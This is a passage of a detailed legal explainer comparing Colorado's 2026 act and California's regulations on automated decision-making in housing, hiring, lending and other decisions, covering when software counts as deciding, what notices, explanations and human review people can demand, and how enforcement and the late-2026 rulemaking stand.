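# Colorado's and California's rules on automated decisions and the right to human review

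## What are the two sets of rules, and where do they stand?

Colorado and California have written rules for organisations that use software to decide who gets a job, a loan, a home, a school place or medical care. Both states call this software automated decision-making technology (ADMT). Their definitions differ, but both cover programs that process personal data and whose output makes a decision about a person or is used in making one. Both sets of rules become binding on 1 January 2027. Colorado's are in a statute, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (the 2026 Colorado act), which replaces a more demanding act from 2024. A regulator, the California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA), wrote California's under the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA).

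Suppose a woman applies to rent an apartment in Denver in January 2027. The landlord uses a program to score her application and turns her down because the score is low. Under the 2026 Colorado act, the landlord must have told her beforehand that such a program would play a part, though a prominent public notice is enough. Within thirty days of the refusal, the landlord must give her a plain-language explanation of the decision and the program's role in it. She can ask how to obtain and correct the data the program used. She can also ask for a trained person to reconsider the decision, but the landlord has to offer that only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

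In Los Angeles, the ADMT rules give the same woman nothing if her landlord is a small firm or if a person took a real part in the decision. If the landlord is a large firm and left the decision to software, she gets more than she would in Denver. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), a column for the privacy profession's association, lists the protections: a detailed notice before the decision, an explanation on request, and either a way to opt out of the software or an appeal to a person who can overturn the result.

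### A statute and a set of regulations

The 2026 Colorado act rewrites one part of the Colorado Consumer Protection Act, the state's general law against deceptive business practices. Colorado officials also abbreviate that law as CCPA, so the abbreviation can refer to either state's law. The act places duties on two kinds of company, developers and deployers. A developer builds or sells the system and must give its customers documentation covering the system's intended uses, known harmful uses, categories of training data, known limitations, and instructions for human review where that applies. A deployer uses the system to make decisions about people and must give those people the notices and rights the act requires. Both must keep records for at least three years.

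Most of what an individual can demand in Colorado depends on an "adverse outcome", such as a denial, a termination or a material cut in access. Materially worse terms also count if they are likely to limit, delay or effectively deny access, so a renter whom the software steers to a far larger deposit than similar tenants pay may have the same rights as one whom the landlord refuses outright. When Governor Jared Polis signed the bill on 14 May 2026, Senate President James Coleman described applying for a job and hearing nothing, then getting it two weeks later by applying "as James, not Rashad", according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026). His story did not involve software, but he used it to argue that technology should not discriminate in that way either.

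The legislature left much of the detail to the attorney general. According to the Colorado Department of Law's *Statement of Basis, Specific Statutory Authority, and Purpose* (2026), the attorney general must write rules by 1 January 2027 on what a deployer must disclose after an adverse outcome and on how the rights to correction and human review work. Rules on the rest of the act are optional, including rules on the phrase "materially influence", the act's test of whether a system's output counted enough in a decision for the act to apply.

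The substance of California's rules is all in regulations. The statute, the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), has so little on automated decisions that Zweifel-Keegan calls it "essentially a placeholder". Voters amended it by ballot measure in November 2020, creating the California Privacy Protection Agency and instructing it to write rules on people's rights to learn about automated decisions and to opt out of them. According to the agency's *CCPA Updates, Cybersecurity Audits, Risk Assessments, Automated Decisionmaking Technology (ADMT)*, it first invited comments in February 2023 and opened the formal process in November 2024. Its board adopted the text on 24 July 2025, and the state office that vets regulations approved it on 22 September. The package took effect on 1 January 2026, but businesses got an extra year to comply with the rules on automated decisions.

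The CPPA can therefore rewrite its own rules, within the CCPA's limits, through another rulemaking. Colorado's attorney general can fill gaps in the act, but only the legislature can add or remove a right.

The starting dates also work slightly differently. The 2026 Colorado act applies only to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027. In California, a business already using ADMT on that date must comply from then, and one that adopts it later must comply from first use (DLA Piper, 2025).

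### Who must comply

The CCPA binds a for-profit company doing business in California that meets any one of three tests:

- It has annual gross revenue above $26.625 million, the figure in Orrick's *California Privacy Protection Agency increases fines and penalties for 2025* (2024).
- It buys, sells or shares the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households a year. (Zweifel-Keegan's summary has "processing", which is wider than the statute's verbs.)
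- It earns at least half its revenue from selling or sharing personal information.

The revenue threshold rises with inflation every other January, and Zweifel-Keegan expects it to be about $28 million for 2027. Under the provision that Counsel Stack reproduces, the agency has until 15 January to post the new figure, so a company near the threshold may not know for the first two weeks of the year whether the ADMT rules apply to it.

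Colorado's act has no size threshold. Any "person doing business in Colorado" that deploys a covered system is a deployer, and Zweifel-Keegan confirms that this includes nonprofits. A landlord with one building and a subscription to a scoring service has the same duties as a national letting company. The act protects job applicants who live in Colorado and anyone a company evaluates for an opportunity in Colorado, which would cover a Kansan applying for a flat in Denver. The CCPA protects California residents, including employees and job applicants.

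Small landlords, however, rarely run a scoring program themselves and instead buy the score from a screening firm. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) acknowledges that the act "does not explicitly contemplate" a deployer relying on a system that someone else operates. The department asked the public who should have to make the disclosures when, for example, a staffing agency runs the tool and an employer acts on its output.

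Colorado's rules cover "consequential" decisions, and California's cover "significant" ones. Their lists of covered domains share five entries and differ on two.

| Domain | Colorado: consequential decision | California: significant decision |
|---|---|---|
| Housing | Lease or purchase of a home in Colorado | Yes |
| Work | Employment only | Employment and independent contracting |
| Education | Enrolment and opportunities | Enrolment and opportunities |
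| Loans and financial services | Yes | Yes |
| Health care | Yes, but with a broad exemption | Yes |
| Insurance | Yes, but with a broad exemption | No |
| Essential government services and public benefits | Yes | No |

Colorado also covers more decisions within each domain. California's rules cover the "provision or denial" of the service or opportunity itself. The 2026 Colorado act also covers eligibility and selection, as well as price and other terms that are likely to shut a person out in practice.

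Two of the Colorado entries cover less than they appear to. An insurer subject to the state's separate insurance law on algorithms and outside consumer data automatically complies with the 2026 act for its insurance business, so someone who loses cover because of a model will mostly have to rely on insurance law. Organisations under HIPAA, the federal health-privacy law, are exempt from nearly all of the act except when they hire. They must still give patients a general notice about advanced technologies and make specific disclosures when software determines who gets financial help with a bill. The act does cover lenders and schools, but they can reuse their existing federal notices and procedures if they meet certain conditions.

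California's rules also have gaps, which come from the CCPA rather than the ADMT regulations. The CCPA exempts medical information that HIPAA protects, data covered by the federal financial-privacy law, and much of the use of consumer reports that the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act regulates. Tenant-screening reports often count as consumer reports under that act, so the last exemption may apply to the renter in Los Angeles even if her landlord is large.

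### Who enforces the rules, and what a violation costs

In Colorado, only the attorney general can enforce the act's disclosure duties and consumer rights. A violation is a deceptive trade practice. The act sets no penalty amount, so the Colorado Consumer Protection Act's general maximum of $20,000 per violation applies, with each affected consumer or transaction counted separately.

If a violation looks fixable, the attorney general must send the company a notice of violation and wait sixty days for a fix before suing, unless the company broke the rules knowingly or repeatedly. The sixty-day provision expires on 1 January 2030. It is lenient toward a landlord who never sent the explanation, because sending it late may count as a fix even if someone else has rented the flat by then.

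The same subsection requires the attorney general to report to the legislature each January, starting in 2028, on the cases brought and the cure periods offered and missed. Because the whole subsection expires together, only two reports are guaranteed, in 2028 and 2029. The legislature appropriated $46,190 for the first year, assuming an extra 0.4 of a full-time post. That is not much for a law covering most large decisions that companies make about Coloradans, though the department can draw on its existing consumer-protection staff.

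The renter in Denver can't sue under the act, because it creates no new private right of action. She can still bring a claim under Colorado's anti-discrimination laws if she suspects that the score served as a proxy for her race or disability, and the landlord's compliance with the 2026 act is no defence. Courts will divide fault between developer and deployer according to each one's share. The act also voids contract terms that would shift liability for a company's own discrimination onto the other party, with an exception for a developer whose customer used the system in a way the developer never intended.

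The CPPA and the state attorney general enforce California's rules. Since January 2025, the maximum penalty has been $2,663 per violation, or $7,988 for violations that are intentional or involve minors. The $7,988 figure comes from Adapt Agency's *The Escalating Costs of California's New Privacy Mandates* (2026) and is consistent with the statute's original $7,500 plus inflation. Both amounts are due to rise in January 2027. Businesses have no automatic cure period, but the agency may allow them time to fix a violation. As in Colorado, individuals cannot sue over violations of these rules, because the CCPA allows private suits only over certain data breaches.

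California's enforcers do have a track record. In 2025, according to Mondaq, the agency settled with the retailer Tractor Supply for $1.35 million, and the attorney general settled with the publisher Healthline for $1.55 million. Neither settlement tested the ADMT rules, which did not yet apply to anyone.

### The position in December 2026

California's rules are final, and their date is still 1 January 2027. The California Privacy Protection Agency announced that date in *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy*, and Zweifel-Keegan gave the same date on 20 November 2026.

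Colorado's 2024 act never took effect in practice. It was last due to start on 30 June 2026, but the governor signed a replacement before then. Some reports still gave that start date after the signing. Tech Times' *Colorado's AI Law Takes Effect June 30* (2026), published on 8 June, wrongly reported that readers were about to gain a right to appeal decisions made by AI.

One source of the confusion is that the 2026 act does not repeal the 2024 act until 1 January 2027. The 2024 act therefore remained law past its own start date, and the Department of Law cites a section of it as authority for writing the new rules. But only the attorney general could enforce the 2024 act, and according to Tech Jacks Solutions, the attorney general had agreed to a stay of enforcement on 27 April 2026 in a lawsuit against the act. Zweifel-Keegan describes the 2024 act as "never implemented", which seems right.

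The rules meant to complete the new act are late, or nearly so. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* records a first draft on 11 August 2026 and a plan to circulate a revision by 23 September, but the revision is dated 6 October. The public hearing followed on 26 October, and two days later the privacy group EPIC still described the rules as proposed. No final version appears to have come out by early December. The act's duties begin on 1 January whether or not the rules are finished. Davis Polk, a law firm, describes that start date as conditional on the attorney general finishing in time, but the act's effective-date clause contains no such condition.

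Businesses have asked for more time. The attorney general, Phil Weiser, did not move the date but offered in a cover letter to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that such a statement is not binding and leaves "egregious" undefined. The objection has some force, whether or not the Chamber's request for another twelve months is justified. Weiser has reached the state's limit of two consecutive terms and leaves office in January 2027, so a successor will decide how lenient to be.

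## When is a decision automated enough to be covered?

In both states, every right under the ADMT rules depends on how much the software contributed to the decision. If a person did enough of the deciding, the company owes no notice, explanation or appeal under those rules, even in a covered field such as hiring. The company makes this judgement first, on its own. If an employer concludes that the rules don't cover its software, an applicant may never learn that it used any.

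Suppose an employer large enough to fall under California's rules advertises a job and gets 200 applications. Software ranks them. A recruiter reads the top 20 files, invites five people to interview and never opens the other 180. The applicants ranked 12th and 150th get the same rejection, but the recruiter has read only the 12th applicant's file. No court or regulator has applied any of these tests yet, so the answers below rest on their wording.

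| Test | Ranked 12th, file read | Ranked 150th, file never opened |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado, 2024 act (never applied) | Covered | Covered |
| Colorado, 2026 act, wider proposed rule (Standard 1) | Probably covered | Covered |
| Colorado, 2026 act, narrower proposed rule (Standard 2) | Probably not covered | Covered |
| California, November 2024 draft | Depends how far the recruiter relied on the rank | Covered |
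| California, final rules | Not covered if the recruiter understood the ranking | Probably covered |

### Colorado's two acts

The 2024 Colorado act covered any AI system that made a consequential decision or was a "substantial factor" in making one. It defined that phrase loosely, requiring only that the system's output assist in the decision and be capable of altering the result. Both applicants' cases would easily have met that test, because a ranking that determines which files a recruiter opens could have changed the result for either.

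Colorado's 2026 act covers technology that companies use to "materially influence" a consequential decision. To meet that standard, the technology's output must be a "non-de minimis factor" in the decision, meaning more than a negligible one. It must also affect the outcome, "including by constraining, ranking, scoring, recommending, classifying" or otherwise meaningfully altering how the company decides. The act excludes incidental, trivial and clerical uses.

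The main change is that an output must now affect the result, whereas before it was enough that it could alter it. Mondaq's *The Colorado AI Policy Work Group Proposes an Updated Framework*, discussing a proposal that used the same new phrase, calls this a higher bar. That is true for a score that is kept on file but plays no part in the decision. The bar has risen less for software that ranks people, because the act lists ranking as one way to affect an outcome.

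The applicant ranked 150th is covered because his rank is the reason nobody opened his file. The applicant ranked 12th is a harder case because the recruiter opened her file due to her rank, then rejected her for reasons that may or may not have included it. The act alone does not settle whether she is covered, so the attorney general's rules on the phrase matter a great deal.

### California's drafts and final text

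California's test was originally broader than Colorado's is now. According to Inside Privacy's *CPPA Releases Draft Automated Decisionmaking Technology Regulations*, the draft prepared for a December 2023 board meeting covered any system that used computation to make a decision or simply to "facilitate human decisionmaking".

By November 2024 the agency had added the qualifier "substantially". The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Proposed Text (CCPA Updates, Cyber, Risk, ADMT, and Insurance Regulations)* (2024) covered technology that executed a decision, replaced human decision-making or substantially facilitated it. Technology substantially facilitated a decision if its output was "a key factor" in a person's decision, such as a score that a reviewer used as "a primary factor". The applicant ranked 12th would have had rights under that draft if the recruiter relied heavily on the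 ranking when choosing five people from the 20.

In May 2025 the agency changed "facilitate" to "replace", which removed most software that only advises a person. Under the final *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026), ADMT must "replace human decisionmaking or substantially replace human decisionmaking". A business substantially replaces it by using the output to make a decision "without human involvement". For a person's part to count as human involvement, that person must:

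- know how to interpret and use the output to make the decision;
- review and analyse the output, along with any other information relevant to making or changing the decision; and
- have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

All three are necessary. The agency was slightly imprecise about this in its *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* (2025), which described the target as use "without any human involvement". Someone who glances at a screen and clicks "approve" is involved in the ordinary sense, but does not meet the regulation's definition. The agency said it chose the narrower test partly because it would be simpler for businesses to implement, and that it might revisit the definition later.

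JD Supra's *New CCPA Risk Assessment and Automated Decision-making Technology Regulations* points out ambiguities in the rule's wording. "Replace" and "substantially replace" both seem to mean deciding without a person, so it is unclear what the second phrase adds. A company might also argue that software cannot "replace" a person in a decision no person ever made. That argument looks weak, because the agency consistently explains the rule in terms of whether a person is involved now, not who used to decide.

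Whether California's rules cover the decision about the applicant ranked 12th depends on what the recruiter knew. The recruiter read her file and could have invited her. If the recruiter also understood what the ranking measured, the applicant has no ADMT rights in California. If the recruiter did not know whether the software ranked people by skill or by how long they were likely to stay, the decision is covered.

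The applicant ranked 150th is probably covered, because nobody analysed anything about him. His employer could argue that it made a single decision, choosing five people out of 200, and that a person made it. But the agency's answers to public comments, in *FSOR Appendix B*, weigh against that argument. The agency rejected some businesses' request that a reviewer only need to be equipped to analyse outputs "when appropriate", without having to review each result. It also declined to exempt search-term software that recruiters use to narrow a pool, because the rules would apply if that software made a significant decision without human involvement. Neither answer deals with rankings directly, and a separate exception for hiring may limit what he can demand.

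### Can a token reviewer take a decision outside the rules?

Critics told the agency that the final California text lets companies "self-certify" out of regulation by giving a person "even glancing involvement". They said businesses had used the same strategy to avoid Local Law 144, New York City's law on automated hiring tools. Others raised automation bias, the tendency of people to rely too much on software output, and asked the agency to require that reviewers have enough time and resources as well as authority.

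The California Privacy Protection Agency replied that the definition is a "clear performance-based standard". It said that a business that uses ADMT and declares itself exempt is breaking the law, and that analysing an output already includes "devoting the necessary time and resources" to it. On bias, the agency pointed to existing anti-discrimination laws and to its rules on risk assessments, the written analyses of privacy risk that businesses must prepare for some uses of data.

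The agency is right about the wording. A recruiter who approves 180 rejections with one click has not analysed them, regardless of the company's written policy. The agency's answer on how anyone would detect this is weaker. The person affected gets no notice that might prompt a complaint. The agency also dropped a plan for businesses to send it shortened risk assessments, so unless it asks for a full report, it will receive mainly counts and a signed statement. A business that thinks its reviewer takes it outside the rules would not count the system as ADMT.

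The reply on automation bias mostly fails to address the problem. A recruiter can study every file, have full authority and still defer to the software whenever in doubt. This is not necessarily unlawful discrimination, and the decision would still count as a human one.

### Tools that do not count

Both states exclude similar everyday tools, including antivirus programs, spam filters, spellcheckers, calculators and databases. In California, the exclusion applies only if the tool does not replace human decision-making. Colorado has no such condition except for spreadsheets, which must require human analysis and must not use machine learning or a language model. If an employer's database query automatically rejects everyone without a degree, the exclusion does not apply in California, but a Colorado employer could at least argue that the tool is just a database.

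The 2024 California draft gave two examples, which the agency later deleted as unnecessary. A business was using ADMT if it ran a statistical analysis of its best managers in a spreadsheet, then looked for junior staff with the same traits and promoted them. But a manager who combined colleagues' evaluation scores in a spreadsheet and then decided on promotions was not using ADMT, because the spreadsheet only organised people's judgements.

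Colorado also excludes tools used "solely" to summarise, organise, translate, draft, route or present information for human review. A program that condenses each of 200 CVs into a paragraph would probably fall outside the act. If it also adds a score or a "strong match" label, the act probably covers it. The exclusion is fairly generous, since a summary that omits an applicant's best qualification can harm their chances as much as a low score.

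A further exclusion covers chatbots that give consumers information or recommendations, provided that nobody markets, configures or intends them for consequential decisions and that their terms of use forbid that use. This should not protect a recruiter who pastes CVs into a general chatbot and asks for a ranking, because the recruiter then intends to use it for a consequential decision. CCIA, a technology trade association, asked for a broader exclusion in its *Comments on Colorado ADMT Rulemaking* (2026). It wanted a presumption that general-purpose AI tools do not trigger the act if a person keeps full authority over the decision, even if that person refers to the output. The recruiter would then be presumed to fall outside the act.

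### Colorado's two proposed standards

The 2026 act does not define "de minimis". In August 2026 the Colorado Department of Law proposed two definitions and asked the public which to adopt.

Standard 1 covers a decision unless the output had only "a trifling, trivial, or incidental impact" on the outcome. The decision can be covered even if other things mattered more. Standard 2 covers a decision only if the output was "a substantial factor". One sign that it wasn't is that other, independent information played a significantly larger role. If a landlord gives a screening score a quarter of the weight and bases the rest on income and references, the decision is covered under Standard 1 but might not be under Standard 2.

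Standard 2 reuses the phrase "substantial factor" from the 2024 act but omits the act's definition, which was so loose that the phrase was easy to satisfy. "Substantial" now has something closer to its ordinary meaning, so Standard 2 excludes many more decisions.

Standard 1 is the more natural reading of the statute, since many factors are neither trifling nor substantial. One argument for Standard 2 is that the act already excludes "trivial" and "incidental" uses in a separate clause, so "de minimis" should mean something more. But statutes are often redundant, so this seems a weak reason to read "more than trifling" as "substantial".

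Both standards start from the same presumption. The department would presume material influence if the software produced a score, rank, recommendation or similar output that met three conditions:

- It was about the individual concerned.
- The decision-maker reviewed it before or during the decision, or someone used it to screen what the decision-maker saw.
- It was consistent with the outcome.

The company can then rebut the presumption, but the evidence it needs differs considerably between the two standards. Under Standard 1, the question is whether the decision-maker formed a judgement independently of the software. A company could show that the decision-maker recorded a view before seeing the output, never saw it, or decided against it. It could also show that something else determined the decision, such as a documented minimum grade that it applied to everyone.

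Under Standard 2, the company could show that the decision-maker independently reviewed substantial other information that was consistent with the outcome, and had the authority and subject knowledge to decide. This is close to California's human involvement test. The evidence would still count even if the decision-maker saw the score before reading the file.

The applicant ranked 12th would probably lose her rights if Standard 2 replaced Standard 1. Her rejection is arguably consistent with her rank, since the employer wanted five people and she was outside the top five. But the proposal does not explain how to judge consistency for a ranking. She could equally be seen as a strong candidate whom the recruiter rejected against the software's advice, in which case no presumption would arise. If the presumption does apply, the employer would struggle to rebut it under Standard 1, because the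 recruiter used the ranking from the start. Under Standard 2, a competent recruiter's reading of her file would probably be enough to rebut it.

The applicant ranked 150th is covered under both, because the ranking screened him out and there was no independent review. Standard 1's example of a decision-maker who "did not view" the output should not help the employer, even if the recruiter never scrolled down to his name, because his rank was still the reason for the rejection. The employer would have a stronger case if the applicant also lacked a licence that it required of every applicant.

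According to the US Chamber's comments, the 6 October interim draft adopts Standard 2. Crenshaw says the draft also lets companies rely on consistently applied cut-offs, which in August appeared only under Standard 1. If the final rules keep both, Colorado's test will be much closer to California's than the statute's wording suggests.

### Does agreement with the software prove influence?

The Chamber supports Standard 2 but objects to the accompanying presumption. Crenshaw argues that treating agreement with the software as a sign of influence "conflates correlation with causation". The presumption applies even when a trained reviewer reaches the same answer independently, so the rule "penalizes accuracy rather than measuring it". Crenshaw adds that this gives companies less reason to have people review decisions.

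A single agreement between a recruiter and a program is very weak evidence of whether the recruiter judged independently or copied the program. Suppose each independently makes a yes-or-no judgement, each is right nine times in ten, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will agree 82% of the time, compared with 100% if the recruiter copies the program.

Agreement is only one of the conditions, though, and it narrows the presumption by excluding every case in which the decision-maker went against the software. The presumption applies only when the software produced an output about the person, the output reached the decision-maker or shaped what they saw, and the decision matched the output. It seems reasonable to ask the company for an explanation in those cases, since it has the recruiter's notes and the rejected applicant does not.

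The objection is also stronger against Standard 1 than against Standard 2, which the department has reportedly chosen. Under Standard 2, a reviewer's independent study of the file rebuts the presumption even if the reviewer reaches the same answer as the software. That gives companies a reason to carry out human review and keep a record of it.

The Chamber would remove the agreement condition and base the test on the reviewer's authority, knowledge and independent work. Without a presumption, the attorney general would probably have to prove how a recruiter reached a decision, largely from records that the employer chose to keep. The present draft places a real burden on careful employers, who must document decisions that the software did not influence. But they must keep compliance records anyway, and a short note of the recruiter's reasons for each rejection would often be enough.

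## What can a person demand before and after a decision?

Under the 2024 Colorado act, a company that decided against someone had to state its principal reasons, including how far the AI system had contributed. It had to let the person correct any wrong personal data the system had processed and offer an appeal, with human review "if technically feasible". The company could withhold the appeal only if an appeal was not in the person's best interest, for instance because a delay might endanger their life or safety.

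The 2026 act, as the Colorado General Assembly passed it, offers "meaningful human review and reconsideration", but only "to the extent commercially reasonable". This limit applies to the whole right. In the 2024 act, technical feasibility limited only the human part of the appeal, so a person could still appeal when human review was not technically feasible.

The 2026 act's exception is also much easier for a company to rely on. Suppose a lender turns down 50,000 applications for small loans each year, 2% of those applicants ask for a review, and each review takes half an hour, for a total of 500 hours of work. An employee can read a file, so the reviews are clearly feasible and the 2024 act would have required them. Under the 2026 act, the lender can argue that the reviews cost more than such small loans justify, and it holds most of the evidence about its own costs. Someone refused a mortgage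 has a better case for review than someone refused a $300 loan, even if the software made the same mistake about both.

The 2026 act is stronger in one respect, because it defines human review in some detail. The 2024 act never defined it, so a company could have argued that a quick glance at the file was enough. Although a person is less certain to get a review under the 2026 act, any review they get should be better.

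### A Colorado case from notice to review

The renter in Denver, for example, has a landlord who scores her application with a program. Before the decision, the landlord must tell her that it uses such a program and how she can learn more, but a prominent link to this information near the application form is enough. She has no right to opt out.

If the landlord refuses her on 4 January 2027, the landlord has until 3 February to describe the decision and the program's role in it. The landlord must also explain her rights and how to find out the program's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of data it used.

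Unlike the 2024 act, the statute does not expressly require reasons, so a landlord could argue that "we used an automated score and declined your application" is enough. The August 2026 draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* would restore the requirement. The landlord would have to give the principal reasons specifically, and a reference to "internal standards" would not count. If a score was one of the reasons, the landlord would have to disclose it and the data behind it. If a single fact led to automatic refusal, such as a credit score of 580, the landlord would have to say so. A landlord who could not explain how the program influenced the decision would be in breach, which would effectively rule out software whose results nobody can explain.

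Suppose the renter learns that the program counted an eviction case filed against someone else with her name. She can ask how to obtain her data and correct factual errors, and she can have the eviction removed. The act gives her no right to correct "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations", but the draft lets her ask for reconsideration based on the corrected data. The landlord must then repeat the decision-making process and send her the result. If the landlord got the data from someone else and has no documents to support it, her word is enough to establish that it is wrong. However, the landlord has to correct only its own systems, so the next landlord may buy the same false record from the same screening company.

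She can ask for human review through the same web form. The draft gives the landlord ten days to acknowledge the request and 45 days to complete the review and reply. If she asks on 3 February, the answer is due by 20 March, 75 days after the refusal. If she has to request her data first, that can add another 45 days, for a total of 120.

The draft requires companies to suspend an adverse outcome during a review "where possible". This helps a tenant facing a non-renewal, because she can stay in her home. It is less useful to a new applicant, who could lose the flat during a long review unless the landlord holds it for her.

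### What the reviewer must do

Under the 2026 act, the company chooses the reviewer, who must have authority to approve, change or override the decision. The reviewer must also:

- consider relevant, available primary evidence;
- have training in conducting the review;
- not default to the system's output; and
- have enough information to understand the output's intended use, material limitations, categories of inputs and principal factors.

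The act does not require the reviewer to be a different person from the original decision-maker. Draft Rule 7.7 requires a different person "whenever feasible" and bars the original decision-maker's subordinates from acting as reviewers. Someone who owns one building and has no staff could presumably still review their own decision. The draft also requires companies to protect reviewers from retaliation and from pressure by senior management. The reviewer's answer must give reasons specific to the evidence, and the company must keep a written record of those reasons.

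Under the same rule, ADMT "may not assist" in the review, so a company cannot give the appeal to a second program and have an employee sign the result. But the rule also allows a review to consist of fixing the original program and running the decision again, which seems to conflict with the ban. The draft does not explain how the two provisions fit together, but the most sensible reading is that software can produce a corrected result and a person must judge it.

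### When is a review too expensive?

The draft lists seven factors for deciding what is commercially reasonable, none of them decisive:

- the type of review required;
- the size of the harm;
- whether the harm is reversible;
- the value of looking at the available evidence;
- the company's size and capacity;
- the marginal cost and technical feasibility of the review; and
- the availability of qualified reviewers.

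The company has the burden of proving, with specific evidence, that a review would be unreasonable. The draft presumes that review is reasonable if the harm is "a severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need". The company can rebut this presumption by showing that the review is technically or financially impossible or could not change the outcome. The last ground is a little circular, since it is often hard to know, without doing most of the review, whether it could change the outcome.

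In the first of the draft's three examples, a property manager uses software to predict which low-income tenants will pay their rent, and declines to renew one tenant's lease. She requests her data and finds that it lists rental violations without recording that investigators cleared her of some of them. Checking the software would not help, because it would still lack this information, so the reviewer must consider her evidence. The draft presumes that the review is commercially reasonable because she is losing her housing.

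In the second example, the tenant's data is correct. She has no violations and has always paid on time, but the software predicts that she won't pay. The reviewer suspects a malfunction and decides that the software needs an audit. The company would face a "particularly high burden" in showing that an audit was unreasonable. If the company cannot fix the software, the reviewer must consider her evidence afresh.

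This order seems backwards for most landlords. A landlord who subscribes to a screening service may have no way to audit it, but can read two years of rent payments in a few minutes. NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, argued that meaningful review covers the decision and its primary evidence, and doesn't require a person to audit the system's technical output. Here, that approach would probably get the tenant a faster answer.

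In the third example, a shopper applies for a store credit card at the checkout and is turned down. The reviewer confirms that the software worked and that the shopper's credit score was below the card's threshold. The review can end there, without a substantive look at the underlying evidence.

That result is reasonable for a store card but hard to reconcile with the statute's requirement that a reviewer consider relevant, available primary evidence. The commercial reasonableness limit might justify a shorter review, but the draft's stated reason is that the software "functioned as expected". If that reason were enough, a company could reject many appeals by showing that its software had applied the company's own rule, without ever telling the shopper whether the rule made sense in her case.

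The scope of the housing presumption is also unclear. The lease examples treat losing a home as the denial of a basic need and do not discuss whether the loss is irreversible. The renter in Denver has lost one flat and can apply for others, so her landlord could argue that the presumption doesn't apply to her.

### What survived in October and November

The review provisions became Rule 8.7 in the interim draft of 6 October. The attorney general adopted a later version on 19 November, according to Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, a recruiting newsletter. Staney notes that the rules were still not formally final on 3 December. The main deadlines changed little:

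| Step | August draft | Adopted rules, as Staney reports them |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure after an adverse outcome | 30 days | 30 days |
| Further information about the software | Immediately online or by phone; 10 business days by post or email | 15 days |
| Acknowledging a review request | 10 days | 10 days |
| Completing the review | 45 days | 45 days |

The ban on AI assistance in the review also survived. The cost test probably survived in some form, since Staney links to a law-firm article whose title refers to a "commercial reasonableness roadmap" for human review.

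Under the statute's definition, the reviewer must be trained, have authority to override the decision, consider primary evidence, understand the output and not default to it. In comments for the US Chamber of Commerce on the October draft, Crenshaw objected that Rule 8.7 was too prescriptive, on the grounds that the statute requires only the training and the authority to override. The objection has more force against the independence requirements and the ban on AI assistance, which the department added.

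Crenshaw also objected to several of the disclosure rules. The October draft required companies to name their data sources, and the Chamber wanted them to list categories such as "public records" instead. But the renter with the false eviction record needs to know which database to contact, and the category "public records" would not identify it. The Chamber's complaint about deadlines is more persuasive. A company that did not hold the relevant data would have had fifteen days to list every third party that did, which could be difficult for a firm with many suppliers. Crenshaw asked for 45 days and for a duty to name only the direct supplier.

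The Chamber also opposed giving people their final scores, arguing that they could use the scores to reverse-engineer a company's model. Someone could learn very little about a model from one renter's score, but might learn more through many coordinated requests.

Businesses' objections varied. NetChoice opposed uniform deadlines for review and warned that requiring too much human involvement could bring back the inconsistency that good software reduces. But SIFMA (2026), the securities industry's trade association, said the August deadlines and the treatment of "commercially reasonable" followed its own earlier recommendations. This is some evidence that large financial firms, at least, can accept a 45-day review.

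The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) called the rules a positive step overall but thought they were too weak. In July, EPIC (2026) asked the department to close "loopholes in the legislative text". At the October hearing, its counsel Kara Williams testified that many of the draft rules would let deployers "continue to avoid responsibility". The cost limit is an example, because the company makes the first judgement about whether a review is worth the money, and the person cannot appeal that judgement to an independent body.

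### California's opt-out and its replacement

California gives people more information before the decision. A business must provide a prominent notice when it collects the data it plans to process with ADMT, or earlier. As Zweifel-Keegan summarises the requirements, the notice must cover:

- which kinds of personal data influence the result;
- what the software produces, what the business does with it, and whether other factors or a person also play a part in the decision;
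- the rights to opt out and to get access to information, and how to use them; and
- what happens to someone who opts out.

After a decision, Colorado requires the company to send the person an explanation, while in California the person has to ask for one. The California business must then explain the system's purpose, how the system processed the person's information to produce the output, and how the business used that output in the decision. California's ADMT rules don't include a right to correct personal information. The CCPA includes a general one, but a business that corrects a record under it doesn't have to reconsider the decision.

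The main right is to opt out of ADMT, which means the business must decide some other way. Under the human appeal exception, a business does not have to offer this opt-out if it lets people appeal the decision to a human reviewer. The reviewer must understand the output, analyse it and be able to change the decision, much as the human involvement test requires. The business must explain how to appeal and let the person appealing submit information for the reviewer to consider. The process must be easy and take few steps.

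The business chooses whether to offer the opt-out or the appeal. Most will probably prefer the appeal, since an opt-out requires a second decision process for anyone who wants it, while an appeal requires work only when someone contests an unfavorable decision. Still, California's appeal is a firmer right than Colorado's review because it has no cost limit. A business that finds appeals too expensive has to offer the opt-out instead, unless another exception applies.

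A business could instead have the same employee analyse every case before the decision. This would pass the human involvement test, so the ADMT rules would not apply and the business would not have to give notices or answer access requests under them. It would cost more than hearing appeals if few people appeal. Where the rules do apply, the appeal may be the first time anyone has properly looked at the person's file.

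Two further exceptions remove both the opt-out and the appeal for many workers and students:

- **Hiring and admissions.** The business uses the ADMT solely to assess a person's ability to perform at work or in an educational programme, in order to decide whether to hire or admit them.
- **Work allocation and pay.** The business uses the ADMT solely to allocate or assign work or to set compensation.

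In both cases, the technology must also work for the business's purpose and not unlawfully discriminate. The notice and access rights still apply.

These exceptions matter to a job applicant ranked 150th out of 200 whose file the recruiter never opened. If the ranking measures only how well applicants would do the job, without unlawful discrimination, he can ask how it worked but cannot make anyone read his application. If it also measures how long applicants are likely to stay, the employer probably loses the exception, because likelihood of staying is not ability to perform. He may struggle to tell which kind of ranking it was, or whether it works. The exceptions do not cover promotion, demotion, suspension or dismissal, so an employee dismissed by software should still get an opt-out or an appeal.

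### Do human reviewers correct the software?

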